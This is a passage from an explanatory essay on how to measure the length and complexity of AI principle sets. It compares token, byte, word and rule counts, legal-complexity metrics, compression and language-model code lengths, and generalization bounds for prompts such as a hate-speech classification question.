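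The Declaration is also a short and unusual text. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured how many bytes different languages need for the same content. Their results from three larger collections correlated with each other at above 0.9, but the results from the Declaration correlated with those at only 0.18 to 0.74. The ratio also depends on the translation. Câmara found ratios of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Declaration under the same tokenizer.

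Ratios to English can also mislead. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) explains that they make a tokenizer that handles English badly look better than it is. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, gives an example, again from the Declaration. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, the Chinese version went from 3,334 tokens to 3,360 and the English version from 2,356 to 3,341. The ratio of Chinese to English fell from 1.42 to 1.01 only because the English count rose.

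### Differences within English

A team that writes only in English avoids the largest of these differences. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, mostly in English. The most and least efficient tokenizers differed by about 20–50% in characters per token, and by more on emoji and strings of digits. Essays also had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers.

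The number of tokens per word depends largely on vocabulary. A common rule of thumb equates one token with 0.75 words. Roberts and colleagues found that the DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers average closer to 0.6 words per token for the 10,000 most frequent English words. For words drawn at random from a large English dictionary database, they average 0.35–0.45 words per token, or between two and three tokens per word. A principle written in everyday language therefore has fewer tokens than one with the same number of unusual words, even if the unusual words are more precise.

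Ovcharov found that six widely used tokenizers give almost the same results for ordinary English, between 1.21 and 1.25 tokens per word, but not all current models agree this closely. Serval, who was developing his own tokenizer, counted the tokens in three English collections and got 191,165 with Mistral's Tekken and 286,135 with the Claude 5 generation's tokenizer, about 50% more. Claude's tokenizer isn't public, so Serval used Anthropic's counting service, which Anthropic says gives an estimate.

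Token counts can also change between versions of one product. Anthropic says in its Sonnet 5 documentation that the new tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens for the same text than the old tokenizer did, depending on the content, and tells developers not to reuse old counts. The Opus 4.7 system prompt would have met a 6,000-token limit under the old tokenizer but exceeded it under the new one.

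### Characters, bytes and words

Character and byte counts don't depend on a trained vocabulary, so they stay the same from one model to the next, and anyone can check them without access to a company's tokenizer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character. Aun and colleagues note that such pricing would remove a provider's incentive to misreport tokens.

Both counts still need a few conventions. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and up to four for other characters. Sets A and B have the same number of bytes as characters, but a curly quotation mark would add three bytes but only one character. An accented letter may be stored as one character or as two, a letter followed by a separate accent, so Somide converts all text to a standard form before counting.

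The byte count is stable, but as a description length it can be much longer than a token count. At eight bits per byte, Set A takes 464 bits. If a tokenizer with GPT-2's vocabulary size treated each word and full stop in Set A as one token, the set would take 12 tokens, or about 187 bits. The byte code is longer because it sets aside codewords for every string of bytes, most of which aren't words in any language.

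Bytes do not make languages comparable either. Arnett, Chang and Bergen found that Burmese takes 5.1 times as many bytes as English for the same content. Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026), in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*, compared about 1,000 sentences in several languages, using tokenizers they trained for the purpose. An average sentence had 71 tokens and 120 bytes in Chinese, compared with 42 tokens and 129 bytes in English. Chinese took fewer bytes, even though each character takes three, because one character often conveys as much as several letters.

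Counting characters instead of bytes removes the difference in bytes per character, but not the difference in how much each character expresses. Translators also make texts longer or shorter. In Serval's news collection, the French translations have 18% more characters than the English originals. Under Tekken, each French character also takes 11% more tokens, so the translations take 31% more tokens in total (1.18 × 1.11). Counting characters instead of tokens would remove only the 11%.

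Word counts are also ambiguous because linguists don't agree on what a word is. Arnett and colleagues mention "ice cream", which behaves like one word but contains a space, and Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. In Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, a single word can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus". Changing "do not" to "don't" in an English rule removes a word without changing its meaning.

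Paraphrasing a principle can change all of these counts. "Do not lie" has 3 words and 10 characters, while "Never make a statement that you believe to be false" has 10 words and 51 characters, though an interpreter might give the same verdicts from both. The counts measure a particular wording, so a long principle may be a complicated rule or a simple one stated at length. Careful editing can also shorten a set of principles without making it any less fitted to the collected cases.

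### Reversing a ranking or rescaling it

If a new tokenizer gave every text exactly 50% more tokens, it would leave the order of principle sets unchanged. A reversal requires it to lengthen some texts more than others. Suppose that set X has N_X tokens under the old tokenizer and set Y has more, N_Y. Let r_X and r_Y be the factors by which the new tokenizer multiplies those counts. Set X becomes the longer one only if

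r_X / r_Y > N_Y / N_X

Willison's counts for the Declaration come very close to this threshold. Under the old tokenizer, the Chinese version had 1.415 times as many tokens as the English one. The new tokenizer multiplied the English count by 1.418 and the Chinese count by 1.008, a ratio of 1.407. The English version therefore remained shorter, by 19 tokens out of more than 3,000.

The factors vary much less within ordinary English. In Serval's data, the Claude 5 tokenizer uses 50% more tokens than Tekken on the three collections together, 53% more on another collection and 56% more on a set of news stories. Because the increase is nearly uniform, texts like these would keep their order if their lengths differed by more than about 4%. The order is less stable when texts mix prose and code. In Willison's comparison, the change to Sonnet 5 raised the token count by 42% for the English Declaration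 and by 27% for a file of Python code. A set of principles in plain prose could therefore become longer than one full of code examples if it started out less than about 11% shorter.

Token counts are also less predictable for short principles than for large collections, because a single word can noticeably change the count. Roberts and colleagues show a twelve-word sentence about a fox and a hedgehog that takes between 15 and 18 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Ranking two one-sentence principles that differ by a token or two is therefore not very reliable. Set A and Set B are further apart, at 12 and 15 tokens if every word and punctuation mark is one token. The agricultural tokenizer, which splits "harm" in two, would raise Set A's count only to 13.

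If a team weighs length against mistakes, even a uniform change of scale can change which set it chooses. In the earlier example with 100 verdicts, the 30-bit set with two errors had a total of 50 bits, and the 60-bit set with no errors had a total of 67, so the shorter set was better. Suppose both sets' lengths are divided by five, roughly the ratio between the two codes for the twenty-token principle. The corrections still take 20 bits and 7 bits, so the totals become 26 and 19, and the longer set is now better.

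## Counting rules and exceptions

Unlike a token count, a rule count doesn't depend on a tokenizer, and an Amharic translation of a principle set should have as many rules as the English original. A rule count also seems closer to what people mean when they call guidance simple. But it is difficult to decide what counts as one rule.

### Where one rule ends

Set A has two sentences, "Do not help anyone harm others" and "Treat people with respect." Joining them with "and" makes one sentence with the same meaning, and an author can reduce any principle set to one sentence this way. An author can just as easily split "Do not help anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons" into three sentences, one for each kind of weapon.

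Rewording a rule can also remove its exception. Set B prohibits instructions for making weapons "unless the user asks about history". The sentence "If the user does not ask about history, do not give instructions for making weapons" has no exception, because the exception has become part of the rule's condition.

An exception introduced by "unless" can either withdraw the rule or give permission to act, and the two versions are equivalent only if it just withdraws the rule. Suppose the set also contains "Do not help anyone break the law", and a user in a country that bans instructions for making gunpowder asks how medieval armies made it. If the exception only withdraws the weapons rule, the rule about the law still forbids answering. If the author meant the exception as permission to answer, answering is acceptable, and a version without "unless" needs an additional rule that outranks the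 one about the law.

Principles that software learns from examples can also have exceptions. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) extends Findeis and colleagues' method with a step that rewrites mediocre principles, using examples where they succeeded and failed. The paper lists ten principles from each method. None of the original method's principles has an exception, while five of the extended method's have a clause beginning with "unless" or "except". One of these favors "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The original method's list has 90 words and the extended method's has 166, but a cap on the number of principles would treat them as equally long.

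A rule count corresponds to a number of bits if the rules come from a fixed catalogue. When Clifford and colleagues ran the original method, it produced 100 candidate principles for each dataset, and they selected 30. There are about 2.9 × 10^25 ways to choose 30 items from 100, so identifying one choice takes 85 bits, or less than 3 bits per principle, however long the principles are. The full description length must also account for the catalogue itself, because a language model wrote it after seeing training cases.

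### Conventions and priorities

A counting convention should let two people count the same principle set and get the same number. It has to define a rule, for example as one condition and one verdict, and specify whether each item in a list counts separately. It also has to specify how to count exceptions, exceptions to exceptions, definitions and introductory remarks. Even under a strict convention, the count can depend on the author's choice of words. If each item joined by "or" counts as a separate rule, the sentence about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons contains three rules, but an author who writes "weapons of mass destruction" instead has one.

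Priorities between rules are easy to overlook when counting. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) presents a 26-clause constitution written for experiments on how language models trade off values. Ten clauses give principles for individual values, such as honesty and privacy. Twelve set which of two values comes first when they conflict. The remaining four are conditional or overriding rules, such as one that puts the operator's policy above a user's conflicting request. The constitution has 10, 22 or 26 rules, depending on which of these groups are counted. Including its preamble, which declares the policy binding, and its closing instruction to apply the policy without quoting it would bring the total to 28.

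Che and Wu reversed individual priority clauses and left the rest of the constitution unchanged. A reversed clause requires the opposite choice in every conflict it covers, but the number of rules stays the same.

Ten values form 45 pairs, so twelve priority rules leave 33 pairs without a rule of their own. Some of the missing priorities may follow from the existing rules. If privacy outranks autonomy and autonomy outranks helpfulness, then privacy presumably outranks helpfulness. A complete ranking of the ten values settles all 45 pairs in one line of text. Specifying the ranking takes log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, while 45 separate choices take 45 bits. The separate choices need more bits because they also allow circular priorities, such as privacy over autonomy, autonomy over helpfulness, and helpfulness over privacy.

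Leaving priorities out of a set of principles lowers its rule count, but someone still has to resolve the conflicts. Clifford and colleagues argue that a flat list leaves this to the interpreter, and they found that different ways of combining the same principles often gave different answers. Counting priorities makes a set that settles conflicts look more complicated than one that leaves them open, but ignoring priorities gives authors no credit for settling conflicts in writing.

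### Measures of legal complexity

Legal scholars have worked on similar problems with much longer texts. In *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, Katz and Bommarito (2014) compared the titles, or broad subject divisions, of the United States Code, the main compilation of federal statutes. They treated complexity as the effort a person needs to learn whether they comply with the law.

Katz and Bommarito's framework measures structure, language and interdependence. Van den Belt and Prakken explain it in *Measuring the Complexity of Dutch Legislation* and apply it to 1,120 Dutch acts. For structure, they represent an act as a tree of chapters, sections and smaller parts. The number of parts shows how finely the act is divided, and their average depth shows how many levels a reader has to descend. Citations between provisions show how often a reader has to look elsewhere. For an overall score,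 Katz and Bommarito ranked the titles of the United States Code on one measure from each of the three groups and averaged the ranks.

The measures of language include text length, average word length and word entropy. Word entropy is

S = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the text that each distinct word makes up, and the sum runs over all distinct words. It is high when a text uses many different words about equally often and low when it keeps repeating a few. Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025), in *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*, also divided the entropy by its maximum, log₂ of the number of distinct words, to get a figure between 0 and 1. This figure fell over the decades they studied, even as the Code grew much longer.

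They also measured how quickly new vocabulary appears as a title grows. Doubling a title's length doubles its word count, but they estimated that it would add only about 19% to the distinct words in the title on customs duties, compared with about 64% in the title on the flag, the seal and the seat of government.

Entropy is less useful for short principle sets. Neither Set A nor Set B repeats a word, so both have the maximum score of 1 on Jeong and colleagues' scale. Almost any one-sentence rule, simple or complicated, would score close to 1.

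The choice of measure also matters for comparisons between countries. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) reports that federal statutes in both the United States and Germany had more than 1.5 times as many tokens in 2018 as in 1994. The American growth came mainly with more structural units, and the German growth mainly with more links between provisions. A count of provisions would therefore detect more of the American growth than of the German growth.

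Within one country, different measures can give nearly the same ranking. Among the Dutch acts, the number of structural parts correlated at 0.98 with the number of words, 0.93 with word entropy and 0.92 with citations. Van den Belt and Prakken consider measures that follow size this closely less useful, because legislators may be unable to shorten an act without making it less effective. They prefer a readability score based on sentence and word length, which correlated at only −0.11 with size. They acknowledge that the framework only ranks laws and doesn't show when one is too complex, and that there is no clear criterion for choosing which measures to combine. The measures probably agree so closely because statutes vary hugely in size, so their agreement is a poor guide to principle sets of similar size, such as Clifford and colleagues' two lists of ten.

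### Counting "shall" and "must"

Another approach is to count the words that impose duties instead of sentences or sections. RegData, a project that measures regulation in the United States, estimates the number of obligations and prohibitions in federal regulations by counting five terms: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". QuantGov's *The History of RegData* explains that counting pages misses too much because pages of regulation can differ greatly in content and consequence.

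The original count missed many duties in lists. If "The operator must" introduces five items, the text contains one "must" but imposes five duties. McLaughlin, Nelson and Powers (2022), in *RegData U.S. 4.1 User's Guide*, describe a newer count that includes such items, and expect most users to prefer it. They also warn that RegData's measures of complexity, which include entropy, sentence length and the number of conditionals, dropped abruptly between 2016 and 2017 because of the documents' new format, not the content of the regulations.

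Sets A and B contain none of the five terms because both are written in the imperative. The table gives several counts for three wordings of Set B, assuming that the exception only withdraws the rule.

| Wording | Sentences | Exceptions | RegData terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not give instructions for making weapons, unless the user asks about history. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| If the user does not ask about history, do not give instructions for making weapons. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
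| You must not give instructions for making weapons. This rule does not apply if the user asks about history. | 2 | 1 | 1 | 19 |

The version with no exceptions is not the shortest in words, and a team could change any of these counts without changing any verdict.

Governments that try to reduce regulation have to choose a unit for measuring it, and the choice affects the results they report. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) measured changes in the text of federal regulations in the first year of President Trump's second term. The text lost 0.57% of its words and 0.87% of its restriction terms, so the reduction is about 50% larger by the second measure. On net, one restriction term was removed for every 63 words removed, while the regulations as a whole contain an average of about one for every 96 words.

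Policies that sound alike can also use different units. *Measurement Options for Regulatory Budgeting* (Jones and McLaughlin, 2022) describes how British Columbia in 2001 and the US federal government in 2017 both adopted a policy of removing two units of regulation for each new one. British Columbia counted individual requirements, while the federal government estimated costs to society, but only for major regulations, which make up around 1% of the total each year. British Columbia found 53% of its requirements in guidance documents and only 29% in formal regulations, so a count of regulations alone would have missed most of them. An AI developer could similarly miss most of its rules by counting those in a published constitution but not those in the system prompt.

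Virginia counted requirements in its regulations and words in its guidance documents. *The Virginia Model* (Bull and McLaughlin, 2025) reports that the state cut or streamlined 26.5% of its regulatory requirements and cut 47.9% of the words in its guidance documents. Bull directed the office responsible for the program. Agencies received credit for easing a requirement as well as for eliminating it, so the 26.5% doesn't measure the fall in the number of requirements.

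A text count can even rise when a regulation becomes less strict, because exemptions add words. Simkovic, a legal scholar, reports that word counts distinguish deregulation from regulation less well than an index based on work tasks that is meant to reflect what firms spend on compliance. Similarly, the exception in Set B adds six words and lets the AI system answer more questions.

### When an exception is worth writing

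An exception makes a principle set longer but can reduce its mistakes. *Two-part description length*, the sum L(H) + L(D | H) from Grünwald's account, measures this trade-off in bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, credit it to Rissanen's 1978 work.

Suppose a team has 500 cases with verdicts, and the rule "Do not give instructions for making weapons" leads the interpreter to the right verdict in all but five of them, which are questions about history. The corrections have to list the five misfits, and the number of possible lists is

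C(500, 5) = (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 2.55 × 10^11

Identifying one of them takes log₂ of this number, or about 38 bits. Stating the number of misfits takes another 9 bits, which the team must include whether or not it adds an exception.

Adding "unless the user asks about history" removes all five misfits. The exception has six tokens if each word is one token and the comma isn't counted.

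| Code | Bits for the exception | Bits saved on misfits | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 50,000 tokens | 94 | 38 | 56 bits longer |
| Assumed 3 bits per token | 18 | 38 | 20 bits shorter |

The exception isn't worth writing under the uniform code, but it is under a code that uses fewer bits for predictable words. The break-even point is about 6.3 bits per token. A six-token exception has to remove at least fifteen misfits to shorten the total description under the uniform code, but only three at 3 bits per token. If it corrects only one case, it saves 9 bits, which isn't enough under either code, so the method discourages exceptions for individual cases.

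Real exceptions usually introduce some errors of their own. Suppose the exception about history corrects the five misfits but leads to wrong verdicts on two other cases, where users only pretended to be interested in history. At 3 bits per token, the exception takes 18 bits, and listing the two new misfits takes another 17. The total is 35 bits, only 3 bits fewer than listing the original five misfits without the exception.

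The number of bits each mistake adds also depends on a code. Donoway and colleagues convert the interpreter's probability for each verdict into bits, just as a prior is converted into lengths. If the interpreter always gives its preferred verdict a probability of 99%, a right verdict takes about 0.01 bits and a wrong one takes 6.6. Removing five mistakes then saves 33 bits instead of 38. The exception is still worth writing at 3 bits per token, but not under the uniform code.

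The rule with the shortest two-part description may also not be the one with the lowest error limit under a length guarantee. Suppose the rule without the exception takes 60 bits. With δ = 0.05, the square-root formula limits its true error to 22.1%, including the observed error of 1%. Adding an 18-bit exception removes the observed errors but raises the limit to 23.9%, even though it shortens the two-part total. The square-root formula is loose when mistakes are rare, and the formula for rules with no observed errors limits the longer rule's error to 11.4%. A team should therefore choose its criterion, as well as its code, before it sees the verdicts.

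### Majority and priority

The language a team writes its rules in can affect their length far more than the wording does. Suppose a team has 31 principles, each of which yields "acceptable", "not acceptable" or "does not apply" for every case. Two ways of combining these results take one sentence each in English: "Give the verdict that most of the applicable principles support" and "Follow the first principle on the list that applies."

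Suppose the team has to write the same rules as a decision tree, a chart in which each question asks for one principle's vote and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The endpoints that give verdicts are called *leaves*, and a tree's size is commonly measured by counting them. Clifford and colleagues show that following a fixed order of priority among d principles takes 2d + 1 leaves, while following the majority takes at least 2^((d−1)/2) for any odd d. With 31 principles, priority takes 63 leaves and majority takes at least 32,768.

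The priority tree is small because it can usually stop early. It checks the principles in order, and the vote of the first one that applies determines the verdict. Each principle adds two leaves, one for each verdict, and the tree needs a final leaf for cases where no principle applies.

For the majority tree, it is enough to consider cases in which all 31 principles apply. The tree can reach an "acceptable" leaf only after at least 16 votes for "acceptable", because after only 15, the other 16 principles could all vote the other way and make the verdict wrong. At most 15 votes are therefore unknown at such a leaf, so it can cover at most 2^15 patterns of votes. Exactly half of the 2^31 possible patterns, or 2^30, have a majority for "acceptable", so the tree needs at least 2^30 / 2^15 = 2^15 = 32,768 leaves to cover them.

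This argument gives only a minimum. Every path in the tree has to continue until one side has 16 votes. Even if every principle always applies, 601,080,390 sequences of votes end this way, and each needs its own leaf.

The majority rule needs so many leaves because a decision tree cannot count votes and must have a separate branch for each way they might add up. English can express the rule with the word "most", and a language of decision trees with one extra instruction for counting votes could state it in a few symbols. However, the English sentence doesn't cover ties, which can occur when some principles don't apply. Clifford and colleagues' program compares two answers and chooses the first in a tie, and a full statement of the rule would need something similar.

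Programmers usually limit the number of leaves in a decision tree to keep it readable and prevent overfitting. Clifford and colleagues point out that such limits favor rules that resemble a priority order, even if majority voting would fit the data better. In their tests with the extended method's principles, majority voting matched 64.6% of people's choices on new cases, and learned decision trees matched 62.3%. The difference is consistent with their explanation but about as large as the uncertainty in each figure.

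Adding a principle also has different effects under the two systems. With majority voting, a new principle can change the outcome of any close vote it applies to. On one of Clifford and colleagues' three datasets, accuracy fell once a set had more than 20 to 30 principles, because weaker principles outvoted better ones. With a priority order, a new principle at the bottom of the list affects only cases that no earlier principle covers.

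## Measuring length with a compressor or a language model

In the example with 500 cases, the exception for questions about history was worth writing at an assumed 3 bits per token but not under a uniform code. Compressors and language models can replace the assumed rate with a measured one, because the number of bits they use depends on the text.

### How gzip finds repetition

A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter one from which another program can restore the original exactly. The compressor is therefore a code, and the size of the compressed file is a description length.

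The compressor gzip uses DEFLATE, a method whose specification comes from the IETF, an internet standards body. When a string repeats one from the previous 32 kilobytes of the file, DEFLATE replaces it with a pointer that gives the distance back and the number of characters to copy. It then applies *Huffman coding*, which builds a prefix code with shorter codewords for more frequent characters and pointers.

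Suppose a principle set reads "Do not help anyone make chemical weapons. Do not help anyone make biological weapons." gzip can encode the second sentence as an instruction to go back 42 characters and copy 24, the letters "biologi", and an instruction to go back 44 characters and copy 12. The two instructions and seven letters replace 43 characters. A token count would include every token of the second sentence, and a rule count would add another rule. Splitting one rule into several near-copies therefore adds much less to the compressed size than to either count.

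### Why a single sentence barely compresses

Short principles rarely contain repeated strings. Set A has no string of three or more characters that occurs twice, and Set B has only "ons", in "instructions" and "weapons". DEFLATE can't refer back to strings shorter than three characters, so it saves almost nothing on either set. It also has no information about English beyond what the file contains. A person who reads "Treat people with" expects a word such as "respect" or "kindness", but gzip needs about as many bits for "respect" as for the same letters in a scrambled order.

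The gzip format adds overhead to every file. Deutsch's *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (1996) requires a header of at least 10 bytes, which identifies the format and has room for details like the time of the last change. Another 8 bytes at the end record the original size and a number for detecting damage. Together they take at least 144 bits, more than twice the 60 bits assumed for the twenty-token principle. The header may also contain the file's original name, in which case renaming "a.txt" to "final_principles.txt" before compressing it would add 120 bits to the measured length of the principles.

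A team could subtract the overhead, but the lack of context would remain. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) compressed the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. gzip reduced the whole file to 32.3% of its size, but only to 48.1% when they cut the file into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one separately, even though they counted the header only once. For LZMA2, a compressor that can look back much further, the figure rose from 23.0% to 50.0%. Each piece was still about 25 times as long as Set B.

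All compression methods have difficulty with small files, according to the documentation of Zstandard, a newer compressor, because they learn from earlier data how to compress later data, and a small file has little earlier data. Zstandard addresses this with a dictionary built from sample files, which the compressor and decompressor both load in advance. A team could build such a dictionary from published company policies, but it would have to do so before seeing any verdicts, because the dictionary would be part of the code.

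### A language model as a code

A language model has already learned from far more text than any dictionary holds. After each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, it takes −log₂ p bits, and the length of a text is the sum over its tokens:

L(text) = −log₂ P(token 1) − log₂ P(token 2 | token 1) − log₂ P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) − …

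Suppose a model gives "Do" a probability of 1/64 at the start of a text, "not" 1/4 after "Do", "lie" 1/128 after "Do not", and the full stop 1/2 after "Do not lie". These four tokens take 6 + 2 + 7 + 1 = 16 bits. The code must also mark the end of the text so that a receiver knows where it stops. If the model gives the end a probability of 1/2, the total is 17 bits, compared with 78 under a uniform code over 50,000 tokens.

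Most probabilities aren't powers of two, so rounding each token's code length up to a whole number of bits would waste space. *Arithmetic coding* avoids this by encoding the text as a whole. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. It then divides that part in the same way for the second token, and so on. In Delétang and colleagues' example, which encodes the word "AIXI" letter by letter, "A" has a probability of 0.45 and leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. The "I" after it has a probability of 0.6 and leaves the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the interval equals the probability of the whole text, and a binary number inside the interval identifies the text. That number is at most a bit or two longer than −log₂ of the text's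 probability. A team that only wants the length can skip the encoding and add up −log₂ of each token's probability.

Delétang and colleagues used this method to turn existing language models into compressors. Chinchilla 70B reduced the 2,048-byte pieces of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size, compared with 48.1% for gzip. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a small, 135-million-parameter language model with several simpler predictors and compressed the 152-kilobyte text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 0.918 bits per byte, less than a third of gzip's rate. The model was very probably trained on this book, so the result may partly reflect memorization.

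These figures exclude the size of the models. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, and when Delétang and colleagues included them, the compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia came to 14,008% of its original size. A length guarantee doesn't require counting the parameters, because the model is part of the code, and the proof requires only that the code not depend on the verdicts. But the bits measure only what a text adds to what the model already contains.

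*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the receiver can contribute. Claude Haiku, a small model, asked ten yes-or-no questions about each arithmetic problem that it had got wrong and the larger Claude Opus had got right. With Opus's answers, 10 bits per problem, Haiku solved 23% of these problems. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19%. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku, and the 10 bits don't measure that contribution.

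A language model can't shorten every text, because the Kraft inequality applies to its code too. Delétang and colleagues trained a small model only on Wikipedia text. The model compressed a larger sample of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but expanded photographs to 215.8% of theirs.

### Guarantees for image prompts

Akinwande and colleagues took the first step toward guarantees based on such lengths in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They used prompts to classify images with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when a text fits an image. A user writes a short text for each class, such as "This is a dog", and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose text has the most similar list. The texts correspond to a principle set and CLIP to the interpreter.

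On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, handwritten prompts had an error of 24.3% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. Under a uniform code, the length guarantee limited the true error to 44.8%. With probabilities from the language model LLaMA-7B, the limit fell to 31.9%. Both calculations used the same prompts, images and CLIP model. The lower limit comes from a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which is related to the length guarantee but also covers a random choice among several prompts. For a single prompt, both depend on −log P in the same way, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter code. Given ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the gaps between the two limits and the training error correspond to about 155 and 21 bits per class.

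Akinwande and colleagues also tested a search that builds each class text one token at a time, keeping whichever token most reduces the error on the training images. The table gives the results for ImageNet and for three of the searches.

| Images and prompts | Test error | Limit, uniform code | Limit, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, handwritten | 0.256 | 0.448 | 0.319 |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 0.180 | 0.471 | 0.266 |
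| OfficeHome, searched | 0.115 | 0.601 | 0.260 |
| CIFAR-10, searched, 20 images per class | 0.138 | 1.675 | 0.634 |

The code matters most in the last row, where images are scarce. A limit of 1.675 is meaningless, but 0.634 at least excludes some possibilities for a task with ten classes. The prompts also seem unable to memorise arbitrary labels, since accuracy fell on both the training and test images as the researchers replaced more of the training labels with random ones.

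The calculation assumes that CLIP's image model wasn't trained on the images used to choose and score the prompts. Akinwande and colleagues couldn't check this because OpenAI, which developed CLIP, hasn't published the training data. They cite an analysis by CLIP's developers that found only a small effect from such overlap, but accept that their own limits might not be formally valid. They also stress that the guarantee depends on a pretrained model for which good prompts exist, and that it doesn't explain why that model works. Guarantees for principle sets likewise depend on the interpreter's abilities without explaining them.

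### "Is this hate speech?"

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, from October 2025, Madras, Safyan and Zhang applied the method to a task much closer to judging conduct. They used ETHOS, a collection of online comments that annotators had marked as hate speech or not. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, classified each comment by answering a question such as "Does this input contain hate speech?" The experiment used between 150 and 300 examples, whereas Akinwande and colleagues had mostly used thousands.

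To find better questions, the researchers ran 200 steps of automated prompt optimization, another method that has a language model rewrite a prompt in light of its mistakes. In most of their runs, the search tried to minimise a limit on the true error instead of the observed error, so it had to weigh accuracy against length. With r for the observed error and n for the number of cases, the limit is

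true error ≤ r + √(2rC / n) + 2C / n, where C = L ln 2 + ln(2√n / δ)

The formula suits small samples with few mistakes, because the square root disappears when r is zero. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so the limit holds with at least 90% probability.

They measured L with a language model that first read some preceding text, which they call a prior prompt. They compared three:

- an empty text;
- a short note that begins "We are trying to find classification labels for hate speech detection" and announces that the prompt follows;
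- a 90-word text that another search had learned, by looking for wording that made four successful prompts from an earlier run as probable as possible.

The preceding text affects only the calculated length. It isn't part of the question that Gemini answers.

| Question | Preceding text | Log-likelihood | Bits | Training error | Test error | Limit | Limit, equal n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
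| "Does this input contain hate speech?" (handwritten) | empty | −39.6 | 57 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 1.977 | 0.818 |
| The same question | short note | −26.9 | 39 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 1.497 | 0.644 |
| Spelled-out definition, optimized for accuracy | short note | −83.3 | 120 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.630 | 0.953 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | empty | −44.5 | 64 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.882 | 0.734 |
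| "Is this hate speech?" | short note | −17.4 | 25 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | learned text | −28.9 | 42 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.695 | 0.587 |

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the question's probability, and dividing it by −ln 2 gives the question's length in bits. The last three questions came from searches that minimised the limit.

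"Is this hate speech?" has the lowest limit, 0.468. The spelled-out definition, which the search found when it maximised only accuracy, has a limit of 1.63. That comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because the search tests some prompts on more examples than others and a larger n lowers the limit. The last column uses the same n for every question and gives limits of 0.468 and 0.953.

Madras and colleagues give the common n as 160, but their adjusted figure of 0.468 for "Is this hate speech?" corresponds to an n of about 250. With 160 cases, their formula yields 0.61. The order of the six rows is the same with either n.

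The errors resemble overfitting. The spelled-out definition had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%, while "Is this hate speech?" had a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. However, the 95% confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the short question's advantage could be due to chance. Penalising length also didn't help in every run. With an empty preceding text, the search chose a question with a test error of 14.9%, slightly worse than the definition's. The experiment covers one dataset and one model, and is only weak evidence that a penalty on length improves verdicts.

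A limit of 0.468 is also far above the measured error of 0.112. If the researchers had fixed the question in advance and tested it once on 160 new comments, the margin at the same 90% confidence would have been 0.085. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is too high to be useful by itself, but they present it as progress because many guarantees for neural networks exceed 1.

The definition takes almost five times as many bits as the short question but still leaves some terms unexplained. It covers statements that express hatred or "prejudice" toward a group with characteristics such as race or religion, "with the intent to cause harm or marginalize". Gemini still has to interpret "prejudice" and "harm", so the 120 bits aren't the full length of a definition of hate speech. A prompt can also be too short to identify the task. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models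 as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that if a family of tasks requires more information than the prompts can carry, some error remains however much data is available.

### Familiar wording and perplexity

A language model assigns short lengths to wording it predicts well. "Hate speech" is a common phrase, so the model gives "speech" a high probability after "hate". After "Do unto others", it will probably give the rest of the golden rule a probability close to 1, so the remaining words will take hardly any bits. An equally simple rule in unusual words takes many more. The code length measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to how simple the rule is to apply.

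Predictable wording isn't necessarily more effective. In one search, Akinwande and colleagues restricted the class texts to a list of English words. The text for frogs was "froggery phthalid auhuhu rippit hideousness". The ten texts together had a test error of 3.3%, compared with 4.0% for handwritten ones. When the researchers added a penalty for improbable tokens, the limits on the error fell and accuracy stayed about the same, but the prompts became hardly more coherent. However, Madras and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gonen and colleagues in which prompts with more predictable wording tended to perform better. This tendency is some reason to prefer a language model's code to a uniform one, though the guarantee holds even without it.

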